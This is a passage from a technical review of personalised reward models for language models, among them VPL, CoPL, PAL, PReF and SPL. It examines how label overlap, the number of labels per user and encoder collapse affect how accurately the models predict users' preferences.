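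The effect is less certain for UltraFeedback-P. According to Argilla, a maker of dataset tools, UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt and 256,000 in all. That makes 64,000 prompts with six possible pairs each, and each pair would share a response with four of the other five. But Poddar and colleagues also give 64,000 as the number of pairs in the dataset, which suggests that they took only one pair from each prompt. If so, shared responses would add almost no links.

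### Users who write their own prompts

People who use a chatbot normally ask their own questions, and even if two of them type the same prompt, the chatbot will usually word its answers differently. Their labels therefore have almost no response pairs in common. By the formula, if 10,000 users each label 8 pairs from a pool of a million, a user would share a pair with 0.6 others on average. This lack of overlap also led Shenfeld and colleagues to supplement PRISM with GPT-4o's predictions.

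*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) is a benchmark that takes its questions and users' past interactions from an existing dataset. For each question, a language model writes one response with access to a list of what a good personal answer should cover, and another that deliberately avoids those points. Each pair is meant to contrast a response that suits the user with one that doesn't, so the benchmark doesn't need to filter out pairs that users agree on. But because the pairs belong to particular questions rather than a common pool, two users would share one only by coincidence, and a method that depends on shared pairs would have none to use.

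Choi and colleagues acknowledge that CoPL needs enough overlap in the pairs users label to train the part that finds similar users, and that very low overlap may limit it. They say existing preference datasets often contain such overlap. This is true where a project's organisers give the same pairs to several annotators, but labels from ordinary conversations may not overlap in this way.

As a remedy, Choi's team proposes using sentence embeddings to link users whose responses have similar meanings. These embeddings are vectors that a language model computes so that texts with similar content lie close together. A user who labelled a pair about back pain could then be linked to one who labelled a different pair about back pain. The team didn't test this, and it could fail because two texts about back pain may lie close together even if one is candid and the other evasive, a difference that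 matters to an honesty user. The links would help only if the similarity measure captured both the topic and the qualities that users disagree about.

VPL is less exposed to this problem because its encoder reads the text of the labelled pairs and doesn't formally require anyone else to have labelled them. But its text experiments always used a shared pool of pairs. Poddar and colleagues name this as a limitation and hope to infer preferences from ordinary conversation.

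### Choosing pairs that reveal more

If a developer can choose which pairs a new user labels, choosing them at random wastes labels on uninformative pairs. VPL infers a probability distribution over user embeddings, which is wide when the user's preferences are uncertain and narrows as informative labels arrive. To choose pairs, Poddar and colleagues sample many candidate sets of two to eight pairs, run the encoder on every possible combination of answers to each set, and keep the set whose answers would narrow the distribution most on average. Two pairs have 4 possible combinations of answers and eight pairs have 256, so the calculation is feasible for short surveys.

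The method selects its questions once, after training, and gives every new user the same ones, so the second question can't depend on the answer to the first. In simulated robot tasks, the selected questions still needed only half as many labels as random ones to reach the same performance. Elsewhere in the paper, Poddar and colleagues say that about two selected questions do as well as eight random ones. They suggest that the method could also work for language models but did not test it on text.

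This method requires a model that has already learned how users differ, whereas a filter requires the researcher to know how every group would answer. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, VPL had learned very little about these differences, at least on the summaries and UltraFeedback-P. A poor encoder could select the wrong questions with high confidence.

Choi and colleagues also recommend choosing informative pairs, because a new user who labels mostly agreed pairs gives CoPL little information about their preferences. How much this would help depends on the number of labels. If 48% of the pool is agreed, a new user who labels two random pairs has a 23% chance of seeing no contested pair. With eight labels, the chance falls to about 0.3%, and the average user labels four contested pairs. In principle, one contested pair is enough to separate two groups, so at eight labels the harder task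 for the model is to recognise which response in a contested pair GPT-4 rated as more honest.

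## Giving every user the same number of labels or a random number

The 0.3% chance applies to a user who gives exactly eight labels. Choi and colleagues ran each of their main tests twice, once with the same number of labels from every user and once with a number that varied from user to user. The average number of labels per user was the same both times, so a difference in accuracy should come from how unevenly the users contributed.

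### The two settings

In the fixed-count setting, each user labels 8 pairs in the tests on summaries and two-group UltraFeedback-P, and 16 in the tests on four-group UltraFeedback-P and PersonalLLM. In the variable-count setting, each user labels a random number of pairs, drawn uniformly from 1 to 15 where the average is 8 and from 1 to 31 where the average is 16.

In the first version of their paper, Choi and colleagues explain that users in the four-group test give more labels because there are more preferences to tell apart. This is sensible, but it means the two-group and four-group tests differ in the amount of evidence as well as the number of groups. The four-group test uses the same pool of pairs as the two-group test but has 160,000 labels instead of 80,000.

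The extra labels seem to help. On pairs held back from training, the network that links users in CoPL predicted 90% of labels correctly in the four-group test and 85% in the two-group test, even though four groups should be harder to separate.

### What the random draw changes

With 10,000 users, drawing each user's number of labels at random barely affects the total. If the draw runs from 1 to 15, the total averages 80,000, with a standard deviation of about 430, or half a percent. The draw mainly changes how the labels are distributed among users. The number of labels per user has a standard deviation of 4.3 when the draw runs from 1 to 15, and 8.9 when it runs from 1 to 31.

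In the 1-to-15 draw, the fifth of users who give at most three labels supply only 5% of all labels, while the fifth who give 13 or more supply 35%. Training counts every label equally, so heavy labellers influence the model much more. But each seen user has 10 test pairs, so the accuracy score counts every user equally, and the fifth with the fewest labels account for 20% of it.

Users who give few labels also share labelled pairs with fewer other users. In the two-group test, a user who gives one label shares a pair with about three others, while a user who gives 15 labels shares a pair with about 46. The average is still 25, as it is when every user gives the same number of labels.

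The variable-count setting also has an advantage for a method like CoPL, because it gives less information about some users but more about how the pairs relate to each other. When a user labels two pairs, the model can learn that people who choose a certain way on one tend to choose a certain way on the other. A user with 8 labels provides 28 such combinations of two pairs, and a user with 15 provides 105. The average under the random draw is 37, a third more than in the fixed-count setting, because the heavy labellers add more combinations than the light ones lose.

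### Why average accuracy should change only slightly

In the two-group test, the groups agree on about 48% of pairs. If the labels contain no errors, a user who labels n pairs has a 0.48ⁿ chance of seeing only pairs the groups agree on, in which case the labels don't reveal the user's group.

Under the random draw, the overall chance is the average over the 15 possible counts:

(0.48 + 0.48² + … + 0.48¹⁵) / 15 = 0.06

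When each user gives a random number of labels, 615 of 10,000 users (about 6%) give no label that could identify their group, compared with 28 when every user gives the same number. Slightly more than half of the 615 give only one label.

Each of these users loses little accuracy. Not knowing a user's group matters only on contested pairs, and a model still gets half of those right by chance. In the fixed-count setting, CoPL correctly predicted 56.9% of choices on contested pairs, so knowing the group added only 6.9 points there. Contested pairs make up 52% of the test, so the gain in a user's overall accuracy was about 3.6 points. The table shows the expected loss of accuracy for users with different numbers of labels, compared with users whose group is certain.

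| Labels given | Chance of seeing no contested pair | Expected loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 5% | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.3% | 0.01 |

Users with more than eight labels gain almost nothing from the extra ones. Averaged over all users, drawing the number of labels at random should lower accuracy by only about 0.2 points.

This is probably an underestimate, since it assumes the model interprets every contested label correctly. The differences between the responses are subtle, so a user with one or two contested labels may still be hard to assign to a group. The estimate also depends on CoPL, which predicts contested choices poorly even with plenty of labels, and the number of labels should matter more for a model that judges responses better. If a model always predicted contested choices correctly once it had identified a user's group, failing to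 identify the group would lower that user's accuracy by 26 points, and the random draw would lower average accuracy by 1.5 points.

Every pair of summaries that differ in length is contested, and every user gives at least one label, so drawing a random number of labels should have no effect if the model uses that one label well. In the four-group test, one label provides at most half of the information needed to identify a user's group, but only about 3% of users give just one. PersonalLLM's users don't belong to groups, and each extra label can narrow the range of mixtures that fit a user's choices, so no number of labels fully reveals the user's taste.

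### What happened to accuracy

The table gives the percentage of seen users' choices that each model predicted correctly, with the spread over three training runs. PAL is a personalised reward model that describes each user as a mixture of a few shared preference profiles (ten in this test).

| | 2-billion-parameter Gemma, fixed | 2-billion-parameter Gemma, variable | 7-billion-parameter Gemma, fixed | 7-billion-parameter Gemma, variable |
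|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoPL, summaries | 96.58 ± 0.09 | 96.19 ± 0.02 | 97.85 ± 0.07 | 97.88 ± 0.01 |
| CoPL, two groups | 63.81 ± 0.16 | 63.45 ± 0.38 | 63.90 ± 0.07 | 63.48 ± 0.13 |
| CoPL, four groups | 62.57 ± 0.38 | 62.08 ± 0.27 | 62.90 ± 0.05 | 61.93 ± 0.02 |
| CoPL, PersonalLLM | 74.85 ± 0.17 | 74.37 ± 0.03 | 74.87 ± 0.19 | 74.76 ± 0.01 |
| VPL, PersonalLLM | 70.84 ± 0.18 | 67.95 ± 0.21 | 70.55 ± 0.16 | 66.18 ± 0.01 |
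| PAL, two groups | 59.95 ± 0.04 | 61.53 ± 0.22 | 62.59 ± 0.06 | 62.47 ± 0.13 |

CoPL's accuracy fell in seven of its eight comparisons, by between 0.1 and 1.0 points. Some of these drops are no larger than the spread between runs, but their direction is consistent enough to suggest a small real effect. In the two-group test, the drops were 0.36 and 0.42 points, a little more than the 0.2 that the simple calculation predicts.

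Choi and colleagues conclude from the PersonalLLM results that CoPL is robust to variable label counts and VPL is not. VPL fell much more than CoPL, losing more than a third of its lead over the uniform model with the smaller base model and nearly two-thirds with the larger one. On UltraFeedback-P and the summaries, VPL with the smaller base model was no better than the uniform model when the counts were fixed, so it had no gain from personalisation to lose. With the larger base model, it led the uniform model by 2.1 points in the four-group test. This lead shrank to less than a point when the counts became uneven, although the spread between runs was also about a point.

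Choi and colleagues relate CoPL's advantage to earlier theoretical work on recommender systems, which found that passing information between connected users helps those with few interactions. But a lack of information about the light labellers doesn't seem to be VPL's only problem, because its accuracy also fell for unseen users, who each provide exactly 16 labels in both settings of the PersonalLLM test. It fell from 71.3% to 68.6% with the smaller base model and from 69.9% to 65.7% with the larger one, almost as much as for seen users.

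The uneven counts therefore seem to have made VPL worse at using anyone's labels. This may be because its encoder learns less from training on very small sets of labels, or because of how Choi and colleagues adapted VPL to sets of different sizes. VPL can work with a varying number of labels, since Poddar and colleagues had already trained it with between two and eight context labels, but they didn't compare this with a fixed number.

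CoPL shows no such pattern, as its accuracy for unseen users rose in four of the eight comparisons and fell in the other four. With 5,000 test predictions for these users, chance alone can shift accuracy by more than half a percentage point. A small fall like the one for seen users could therefore go unnoticed, but a fall as large as VPL's should have shown up.

PAL's result is a reason to interpret the spread between runs carefully. In the two-group test with the smaller base model, PAL's accuracy rose by 1.6 points when the counts became uneven, many times that spread. It still scored slightly below the uniform model's 61.8%, so it hadn't become good at personalisation. In the fixed-count setting, it predicted contested pairs no better than chance and was 3.7 points worse than the uniform model on agreed pairs. The gain probably came from its predictions on agreed pairs moving closer to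 those of an ordinary reward model. Choi and colleagues chose each baseline's learning rate from four candidates, and a different choice in the two settings could have had this effect.

Choi and colleagues seem to have trained the uniform model only once, since its results, including the spreads, are identical in both settings. Retraining it on the variable-count labels would show how much accuracy changes with a different set of training labels.

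Choi and colleagues don't break accuracy down by the number of labels a user gave, so the average could hide a large difference. If CoPL had scored 63.8% for users with at least four labels and the uniform model's 61.8% for the fifth of users with three or fewer, its average would be 63.4%. The actual average was 63.45%, which is consistent with CoPL providing no benefit to a fifth of its users, and equally consistent with a slight loss for everybody.

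Plotting accuracy against the number of labels would show whether accuracy is noticeably lower for users with one label than for the rest. The experiment already contains the data for this plot. Each count from 1 to 15 has about 667 users with 10 test pairs each, or nearly 6,700 predictions, so the sampling error at each count is about 0.6 percentage points.

### How many labels real users give

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, prepared data from real users for testing personalised reward models. One source was Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, receive answers from two anonymous chatbots and choose the better one. The original data had 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users, an average of 2.5 each. Ryan and colleagues required at least five labelled pairs per user, which only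 1,004 users had, so this requirement alone excluded 92% of users.

One further filter removed questions that left little room for taste, such as sorting a list of numbers. Another removed pairs on which five language models all agreed or all disagreed with the user's choice. That left 1,338 labels from 131 users. The median user had 7 labels, but the mean was about 10 because a few users gave many. In the 1-to-15 draw, the median and mean are both 8.

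PRISM's label counts are different, partly because of how Ryan and colleagues count. After filtering, its 723 users have a median of 22 labelled pairs but only 5 conversations. PRISM participants rate several responses at a time, and every two responses become a pair, so four ratings can produce six labels. These labels are less informative than six separate choices, because a user who rates a above b and b above c has already rated a above c.

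Some annotators in Reddit's TL;DR data gave thousands of labels. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which trains a reward model to adapt quickly to new users, removed annotators with fewer than 50 labels from this data, leaving 40 people who gave about 3,750 each.

| Dataset | Users | Labels per user |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, before filtering | 13,383 | mean 2.5 |
| Chatbot Arena, after filtering | 131 | median 7, mean 10 |
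| PRISM, after filtering | 723 | median 22, mean 23 |
| Reddit summaries, active annotators | 40 | mean 3,750 |

A variation on the two-group test shows why it matters that many users give only a few labels. Suppose each user has a one-in-eight chance of stopping after each label. The average is still 8 labels, but a third of users now give three or fewer, and 10% never see a contested pair. If the chance of stopping is 40%, the average is 2.5, as in the unfiltered Chatbot Arena data, and 27% of users never see a contested pair. Choi and colleagues' random draw is more realistic than a fixed count, but it still makes the test too easy for the model.

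The draw also doesn't depend on users' tastes, so every preference group has about the same mix of heavy and light labellers. Among real users, the number of labels may depend on taste. Someone with unusual preferences might find the chatbot disappointing and leave after one conversation, so the model would have the least data about the users for whom data is most needed. A simulation could test the effect of this by giving one group fewer labels per user on average.

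Even tests on real users often use the same number of labels for each user. *One Adapts to Any* limits each Reddit annotator in the training group to 100 or 150 of the roughly 1,900 labels available for training, to imitate the limited feedback of ordinary users. New annotators get 50. *PerSPL* uses the same limits of 100 and 150, and on Chatbot Arena it gives the model 25 labels from each seen user and 12 from each unseen one. Equal counts make it easier to compare methods, but they exclude anyone with too few labels. A test that requires 25 labels per person, plus some for scoring, can only include unusually active visitors to Chatbot Arena.

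Ryan and colleagues keep the uneven counts and split each user's labels chronologically, using the first 70% to learn about the user and the last 30% for testing. The median Chatbot Arena user then has about five labels for learning and two for testing. With so few test labels, the 95% confidence intervals on their Chatbot Arena results are ±4 to 6 points, too wide to detect an effect as small as the one variable counts had on CoPL.

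The number of labels per user in public data may also be too low for some real applications. Ryan and colleagues expect companies to collect preferences over hundreds of conversations with the same person, and point out that academic researchers have no such dataset.

### Accuracy as a user gives more labels

Choi and colleagues trained CoPL in the variable-count setting, then tested it on unseen users with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 labels each. Accuracy generally rose with more labels in both the two-group and four-group tests. Choi and colleagues judge that eight labels are enough in practice.

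For the two-group test, this matches the calculation above. With error-free labels, a user's first label should recover about half of the benefit of knowing the group, and eight should recover almost all of it. Going from one label to eight should add less than two points, because CoPL has so little to gain on contested pairs. A curve that levels off at eight labels therefore shows that eight are enough to assign a new user to one of the simulated groups, but not that they capture a person's taste. CoPL had already learned about those groups from thousands of other users, and every new user's preferences were already present in the training population.

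Accuracy rises less smoothly with the number of labels when the users are real rather than simulated. *P-GenRM* (2026), a reward model that generates a written evaluation, reports results on a filtered version of Chatbot Arena with one to four labels per user. Accuracy was 59.8% with one label, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. The paper's explanation is that one choice could be a one-off, two are too few to establish a pattern, and three are the minimum needed to check a user's consistency. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the fourth label added nothing. The figures are uncertain by around two points, and a test that stops at four labels can't show whether accuracy has levelled off. *P-GenRM* uses three labels per user in its other experiments.

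Ryan and colleagues found a steadier improvement over a wider range of label counts. Their method, SynthesizeMe, has a language model write a short description of a user from that user's labels, then uses the description and some of the labels to predict new choices. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose by about 0.8 points for each additional label between 2 and 15. With five labels, the method beat the same language model given no information about the user.

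Part of that improvement could come from testing different users. To measure accuracy with N labels, Ryan and colleagues kept only the users who had at least N labels and randomly sampled N from each. The result for two labels therefore includes nearly everyone, while the result for 15 includes only the most active users, whose choices may be easier or harder to predict. Testing the same active users with 2, 5, 10 and 15 labels would remove this problem, though few users have that many labels.

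The same method didn't improve in this way on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues suggest that this is because PRISM participants had only five or six conversations, so more labels from one person usually means a longer discussion of the same topic. By contrast, 15 labels on Chatbot Arena may cover 15 subjects. In the CoPL tests, each label comes from a random pair in a large pool, so a user's labels nearly always concern different prompts. Eight simulated labels are therefore probably more informative than eight from a single real conversation.

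Accuracy seems to level off once each user has enough labels. *PerSPL* compares its own method with seven personalised and standard reward models on the Reddit annotators' real choices. Raising the limit from 100 to 150 labels per seen user changed every model's accuracy on those users by less than two points. The two most accurate methods, *PerSPL* and the one from *One Adapts to Any*, improved by 0.2 points or not at all.

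Personalisation can reduce accuracy when each user has few labels. *Aplaud* (2026), a method that trains a small set of parameters for each user of a language model, reports that cutting each user's training data from 100% to 10% lowered accuracy from 68.4% to 63.3% on one dataset and from 79.4% to 69.1% on another. The decline became more noticeable below about 30% of the data. At 10%, the personalised model did worse on both datasets than a model with no personal parameters. The paper attributes this to the bias and randomness of training personal parameters on only a few examples.

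When the number of labels varies between users, those who give few labels are at risk of poor personalisation. If a model treats one accidental choice as a firm preference, its predictions for that user may be worse than the uniform model's. CoPL's simulated users don't make accidental choices, so a single label from them is more reliable than one from a real person. A cautious system could use the uniform model until a user has given a few labels, but choosing the threshold would require results broken down by label count, which the CoPL paper doesn't report.

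The number of labels from similar users matters as well as the number from the user, because the model learns from both. In their test with five writing styles, Zhao and colleagues gave each of 500 simulated users 20 labels but made some styles much more common than others. The 60% of users who preferred the academic style provided about 6,000 labels, while the 5% who preferred the literary style provided about 500. VPL correctly predicted 77% of choices for users who preferred one of the two common styles and 31% for those who preferred one of the three rare ones.

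### More users or more labels from each

A developer who can collect 80,000 labels could ask 10,000 people for 8 each or 5,000 people for 16 each. When Choi and colleagues varied the population size, CoPL did about equally well with either.

The trade-off cannot stay balanced at the extremes. The table shows four ways to divide 80,000 labels in the two-group test, all using the same pool of 25,993 pairs.

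| Users | Labels from each | Chance that a user sees no contested pair | Others who share a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 1 | 48% | 3 |
| 20,000 | 4 | 5% | 12 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 0.3% | 25 |
| 5,000 | 16 | less than 0.01% | 49 |

If the total number of labels is fixed, doubling the number each user gives also doubles the number of other users who share a pair with them. With one label each, nearly half of the users can't be matched to their group. No user connects two pairs in the pool either, so a method that relies on such connections has almost no information to use. Between 8 and 16 labels per user, the chance of identifying a user's group is already close to its maximum, which may be why Choi and colleagues found little difference between 8 and 16.

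A few users with thousands of labels each would be easy to tell apart, but they might not represent the population. This hardly matters in the two-group test, where two users are enough to cover both preferences. It could matter a great deal for PersonalLLM's mixtures, because each new user has a different taste, and a model trained on only a few users may have no similar user to compare with the next one. Choi and colleagues varied the population size only on UltraFeedback-P, where extra users provide more labels but no new tastes, so the experiment can't show how many people a developer would need to cover a more varied population.

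## How the tested models infer a user from a few labels

Because eight labels contain little information, each personalised reward model has a shared part, which it learns from everyone's labels, and a small part specific to one user. The tested models differ in how they infer the user's part from the labels, and in what they assume about the population so that eight labels are enough.

### Learned vectors and ideal points

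The simplest approach is to give each user a vector of numbers and train it along with the rest of the model. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) describes two ways to connect this vector to a reward model. The first puts it in front of the vectors that the language model makes from each word-piece of the text, as if it were an extra word. The second uses it as the weights of the output layer, which computes the score by multiplying each number in the model's last internal state by a weight and adding up the results. If all users had the same vector, either version would be a uniform model.

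Choi and colleagues tested the extra-word version under the name I2E. Ordinary training uses each label to find small changes to the user's vector that would lower the penalty, then makes them. In the two-group test with fixed counts, each pass through the data corrects a user's vector eight times and the shared language model 80,000 times.

A user's vector is useful only if the language model responds to it, and the language model can learn a sensible response only if users with similar tastes have similar vectors. With thousands of labels per user, they probably would. Choi and colleagues argue that with eight labels each, two users with the same taste can end up with unrelated vectors if they labelled no pairs in common. I2E assumes almost nothing about how tastes are distributed, so when labels are scarce it has little else to infer a user's vector from.

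A variant, I2E-proxy, assumes that users' tastes are blends of a few common ones. It learns ten shared vectors and represents each user by ten weights on them, so far fewer numbers have to be learned from each user's labels. To add a new user to either version, Choi and colleagues freeze the shared part and fit the user's own part to their labels in 50 small training steps.

PAL also mixes shared vectors, but gives them a geometric meaning. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, adopted the ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed as an account of human choice. Each person has an ideal point in some space of options and prefers whichever option is closer to it. If z is the user's ideal point, the score is

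r(u, a) = −‖f(a) − f(z)‖², where z = w1 × p1 + … + wK × pK

Here p1 to pK are prototypes, ideal points that all users share, and the user's weights w1 to wK are never negative and add to 1. f is a small neural network that rearranges the space so that distance matches people's judgements. Chen and colleagues leave out the minus sign, so in their version a lower value means a stronger preference.

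Suppose the space is a single scale of response length from 0 to 10, f changes nothing, and the two prototypes are at 1 and 9. A user with weights 0.75 and 0.25 has an ideal point of 3. Between responses of length 2 and 6, this user prefers the shorter one, because the squared distances are 1 and 9. A user with the opposite weights has an ideal point of 7 and prefers the longer one. A label on this pair shows only whether the ideal point is above or below 4, the midpoint between the two responses, so locating the ideal point takes several labels with different midpoints.

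For a new user, PAL learns only the weights. Before the first label, it can start from the average of the seen users. It can't represent anyone whose ideal point falls outside the region the prototypes enclose, such as a user in the example who wants responses of length 0.

Choi and colleagues tested PAL with ten prototypes, using the version in which a user's ideal point is the same for every prompt. Chen and colleagues also describe a version in which the ideal point depends on the prompt, which would suit a user who wants short answers to factual questions and long answers to requests for advice.

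### Weights on shared reward functions

Reward factorisation takes the output-layer version of a user vector and shortens it to a handful of weights. PReF, the model that Shenfeld and colleagues tested on role-played users, computes the score as

r(u, a) = λ1 × φ1(a) + … + λJ × φJ(a)

where φ1 to φJ are base reward functions that all users share and λ1 to λJ are the user's weights. This is the same kind of formula that defines the mixture users in PersonalLLM, except that PReF has to learn the base functions as well as the weights. It assumes that a few dimensions account for most differences in taste. On the PRISM data, with 40 labels from each new user, accuracy improved little beyond six base functions.

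Learning the base functions and the weights at once is difficult because the formula multiplies them together, so the labels can't improve either while the other is meaningless. Shenfeld and colleagues begin with a table of users' choices, with a row for each user and a column for each response pair. Singular value decomposition finds the few patterns of choices that best reproduce the table when mixed in different proportions. These patterns and proportions provide starting values, which further training adjusts to fit the labels. When Shenfeld and colleagues started from random values instead, results varied much more from run to run, especially for new users.

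The formula also leaves the scale undetermined, since doubling every weight and halving every base function gives the same scores. PReF penalises large weights to fix the scale. The decomposition compares users' choices on the same pairs, so PReF needs overlapping labels.

Adding a new user is much easier because the base functions stay fixed, so fitting the weights is an ordinary logistic regression with a single best solution. The penalty on large weights keeps them near zero until the labels provide evidence for larger ones. With no labels, all the weights are zero and every response gets the same score, so PReF can't predict which response the user prefers, whereas PAL can predict what an average user would choose.

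PReF also chooses which pairs to show. After each answer, it searches for the pair whose score gap is most uncertain given the answers so far, whereas VPL fixes its survey in advance. On PRISM, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same formula as PReF but requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. PReF's weights can be negative, so one base function for length can serve both users who like long responses and users who like short ones. LoRe needs two base functions for this, one that rewards length and one that rewards brevity. PReF can also represent a user's inconsistent choices by making all the weights small, which moves every predicted probability towards 50%. LoRe can't shrink its weights this way because their total is fixed.

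The simplest version of LoRe freezes an existing reward model and learns only one matrix, which turns the model's internal state into several scores instead of one. LoRe also averages the training penalty within each user before summing across users. A person with 15 labels therefore has no more influence on the base functions than a person with one, unlike in CoPL, where every label counts equally. For a new user, LoRe freezes the base functions and fits only the weights, as PReF does.

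Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with VPL and PAL on their 84 role-played users, after 5, 10 and 20 answers from each new user. PReF scored 77%, 83% and 85%, VPL 78%, 80% and 80%, and PAL 56%, 59% and 61%. They describe the scores in one place as win rates over unpersonalised responses and in another as a measure of how well the models predict choices. Either way, VPL did as well as PReF with five answers but did not improve between 10 and 20. They suggest that VPL has trouble using many examples at once. PReF refits its weights after each answer, so more answers keep refining them.

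### VPL's encoder

VPL doesn't train anything for an individual user. It has an encoder, a network that takes a set of labels and returns a user vector, and it uses the same encoder for everyone. Poddar and colleagues built it in several stages:

1. A language model turns each labelled response, together with its prompt, into a vector.
2. A small network combines the vectors of the preferred and rejected responses into one vector for the pair.
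3. A self-attention layer, which learns how much weight each pair should get in light of the others, combines the pairs into a mean and a variance for each number in the user vector.
4. VPL draws a user vector z at random from this distribution, attaches it to the vector of a new response, and passes both to a network that computes the score.

Training adjusts the encoder and the scoring network together. For a user with labels D, the aim is to make the following quantity as large as possible:

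average of log p(choices, given z) − β × KL(q(z given D), p(z))

The average is over vectors z drawn from q(z given D), the encoder's distribution for that user. The first term is higher when the vectors lead to good predictions of the user's choices. In the second term, p(z) is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 for each number in the vector. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from p(z), and β sets the size of the penalty for that difference.

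For one number in the vector, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence is

(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) / 2

If the mean μ is 0 and the standard deviation σ is 1, the divergence is zero, but the vector contains no information about the user. If the labels move μ to 1 and reduce σ to 0.5, the divergence is 0.82. The penalty discourages the encoder from giving each training user a separate, arbitrary location, and keeps users close enough together that a new user is likely to land near similar ones.

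The encoder computes a user's distribution from eight labels in one step, and it treats new users the same way as seen ones. The difficult part is training it to infer what a choice reveals about the user. As Poddar and colleagues moved to larger datasets, they had to repeat each training example with four or eight different sets of context labels from the same user. A survey of 100 pairs provides about 186 billion possible sets of eight labels, but a simulated user with only eight labels in total offers far less variety.

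### When the model ignores the user

VPL borrows its encoder and objective from the variational autoencoder, which has a well-known failure called posterior collapse. In posterior collapse, the encoder returns nearly the same distribution for every input, and the rest of the model ignores the vector. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that this also happens in VPL, which then behaves like a uniform model.

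They suggest two causes. Preference labels are noisy and hard to compress into one vector, so the vector is unreliable early in training and the scoring network learns to ignore it. The scoring network also receives the full prompt and response, which may be enough to predict many choices without information about the user. Once predictions no longer depend on the vector, the labels can't improve the encoder. Only the penalty still affects it, so its output drifts towards the standard bell curve, where the penalty is zero.

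Kim and Kim devised a check for collapse. They swap the preferred and rejected responses in all of a user's labels and run the encoder again. The swapped labels describe an imaginary person who disagrees with the user on every pair, so the user vector should change.

This test was run during training on Pets, the small dataset in which two users disagree only about cats and dogs. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, swapping the labels roughly negated the means, so a value near 0.5 became one near −0.5. The variances stayed the same, which makes sense because reversed labels are just as informative as the originals. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the differences between the original and swapped means and variances shrank to zero, so the encoder's output no longer depended on which responses the user preferred.

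Kim and Kim then built SPL, a model that is penalised in training unless swapping the labels changes each mean to its opposite value and leaves the variances unchanged. It also replaces the bell curve with a more flexible distribution and changes how the user vector affects the score. The table gives the percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly.

| | Pets | UltraFeedback-P, two types | UltraFeedback-P, four types |
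|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform model, 3 billion parameters | 57.5 | 62.3 | 57.1 |
| VPL, 3 billion | 99.7 | 62.4 | 57.0 |
| SPL, 3 billion | 100.0 | 63.3 | 61.6 |
| Uniform model, 8 billion parameters | 60.7 | 62.6 | 57.4 |
| VPL, 8 billion | 75.3 | 62.7 | 57.1 |
| SPL, 8 billion | 100.0 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

On UltraFeedback-P, VPL was no better than the uniform model with either base model, which is close to what Choi and colleagues found. But on Pets, VPL with the larger base model scored 75%, well above the uniform model's 61%. A fully collapsed model should do no better than a uniform one, so the collapse in the swap test may not have been complete in every run.

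Kim and Kim's simulated populations look large because they count each training example as a separate user. The two-type version has 55,636 training users and the four-type version has 111,272, each with at most eight labels from a survey of 16 pairs. Both versions have 27,818 users per type. This suggests that Kim and Kim, like Choi and colleagues, built the two-type version from pairs selected for four types, which would explain how a uniform model can score 62% on it.

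These results help explain why VPL did so well in its original test. A small survey can't have caused VPL's failure here, because VPL also succeeded in the original test with a survey of 16 pairs. But that test had two users who disagreed on every pair, so the scoring network could do better than chance only by using the user vector. If users agree on about half of the pairs, the network can improve by learning which responses everyone prefers, and may never learn to use the vector. This fits Kim and Kim's second cause, though nobody seems to have tested it by adding pairs that users agree on back to the original data a few at a time.

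The penalty in VPL's objective can't fully explain why VPL collapses. Kim and Kim's user vectors have 1,024 numbers, and their usual β is 0.000003. Even if every number had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty would be only about 0.0025, compared with a loss of 0.69 for predicting one choice at random. If the penalty alone caused collapse, reducing β should have helped. But when they tried a β ten times smaller, VPL collapsed completely on the two-type data, which it hadn't done at the usual value.

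A vector can vary between users without making predictions much more accurate. Kim and Kim call a number in the vector an active unit if its mean differs noticeably from user to user. On the two-type data at the usual β, with the smaller base model, 88% of VPL's units were active, but its accuracy was only 0.1 points above the uniform model's. The vectors may have recorded which pairs each user labelled rather than which responses they preferred.

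The swap test could distinguish these possibilities because it keeps the pairs the same and changes only the choices. Kim and Kim report it only for Pets, where VPL with the smaller model had already succeeded. The test also covers only the encoder, so it can't show whether the scoring network uses the user's vector. Kim and Kim check this separately by replacing the vector with random noise and seeing whether predictions get worse. For VPL, the difference was negligible.

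SPL's advantage depends on having enough labels. When Kim and Kim gave each user in the four-type test only two to four labels, SPL scored 58.1% and the uniform model 56.9%, which cut SPL's lead from 4.5 points to 1.2. Wrong labels affected SPL much less than having fewer labels did. Reversing a quarter of the preference labels lowered its score from 61.6% to 61.4%.

### CoPL's graph of users and responses

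VPL trains its encoder through a scoring network that can work without the encoder's output. CoPL instead learns the user vectors first, from the pattern of choices without any text, and then trains a language model to use them.

The first stage represents the labels as a graph in which each user and each response is a point. Each label adds a positive link between the user and the preferred response, and a negative link between the user and the rejected response. Each point starts with a random vector of 512 numbers.

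CoPL then updates the vectors by message passing, in which each point receives information from the points it is linked to. A user's new vector is

ψ(W₀ e(u) + M⁺ + M⁻)

where e(u) is the user's current vector, W₀ is a matrix that the network learns, and ψ is a simple non-linear function. M⁺ combines the vectors of the responses the user preferred, and M⁻ combines those of the responses the user rejected. For a preferred response r, the contribution to M⁺ is

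(W₁ e(r) + W₂ (e(r) ⊙ e(u))) / √(n(u) × n(r))

The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two vectors element by element, which lets the effect of a response depend on the user. n(u) is the number of responses the user preferred and n(r) is the number of users who preferred r, so a response that many people chose has less effect on each of them. Rejected responses use the same formula with their own matrices. CoPL updates the responses from their users in the same way.

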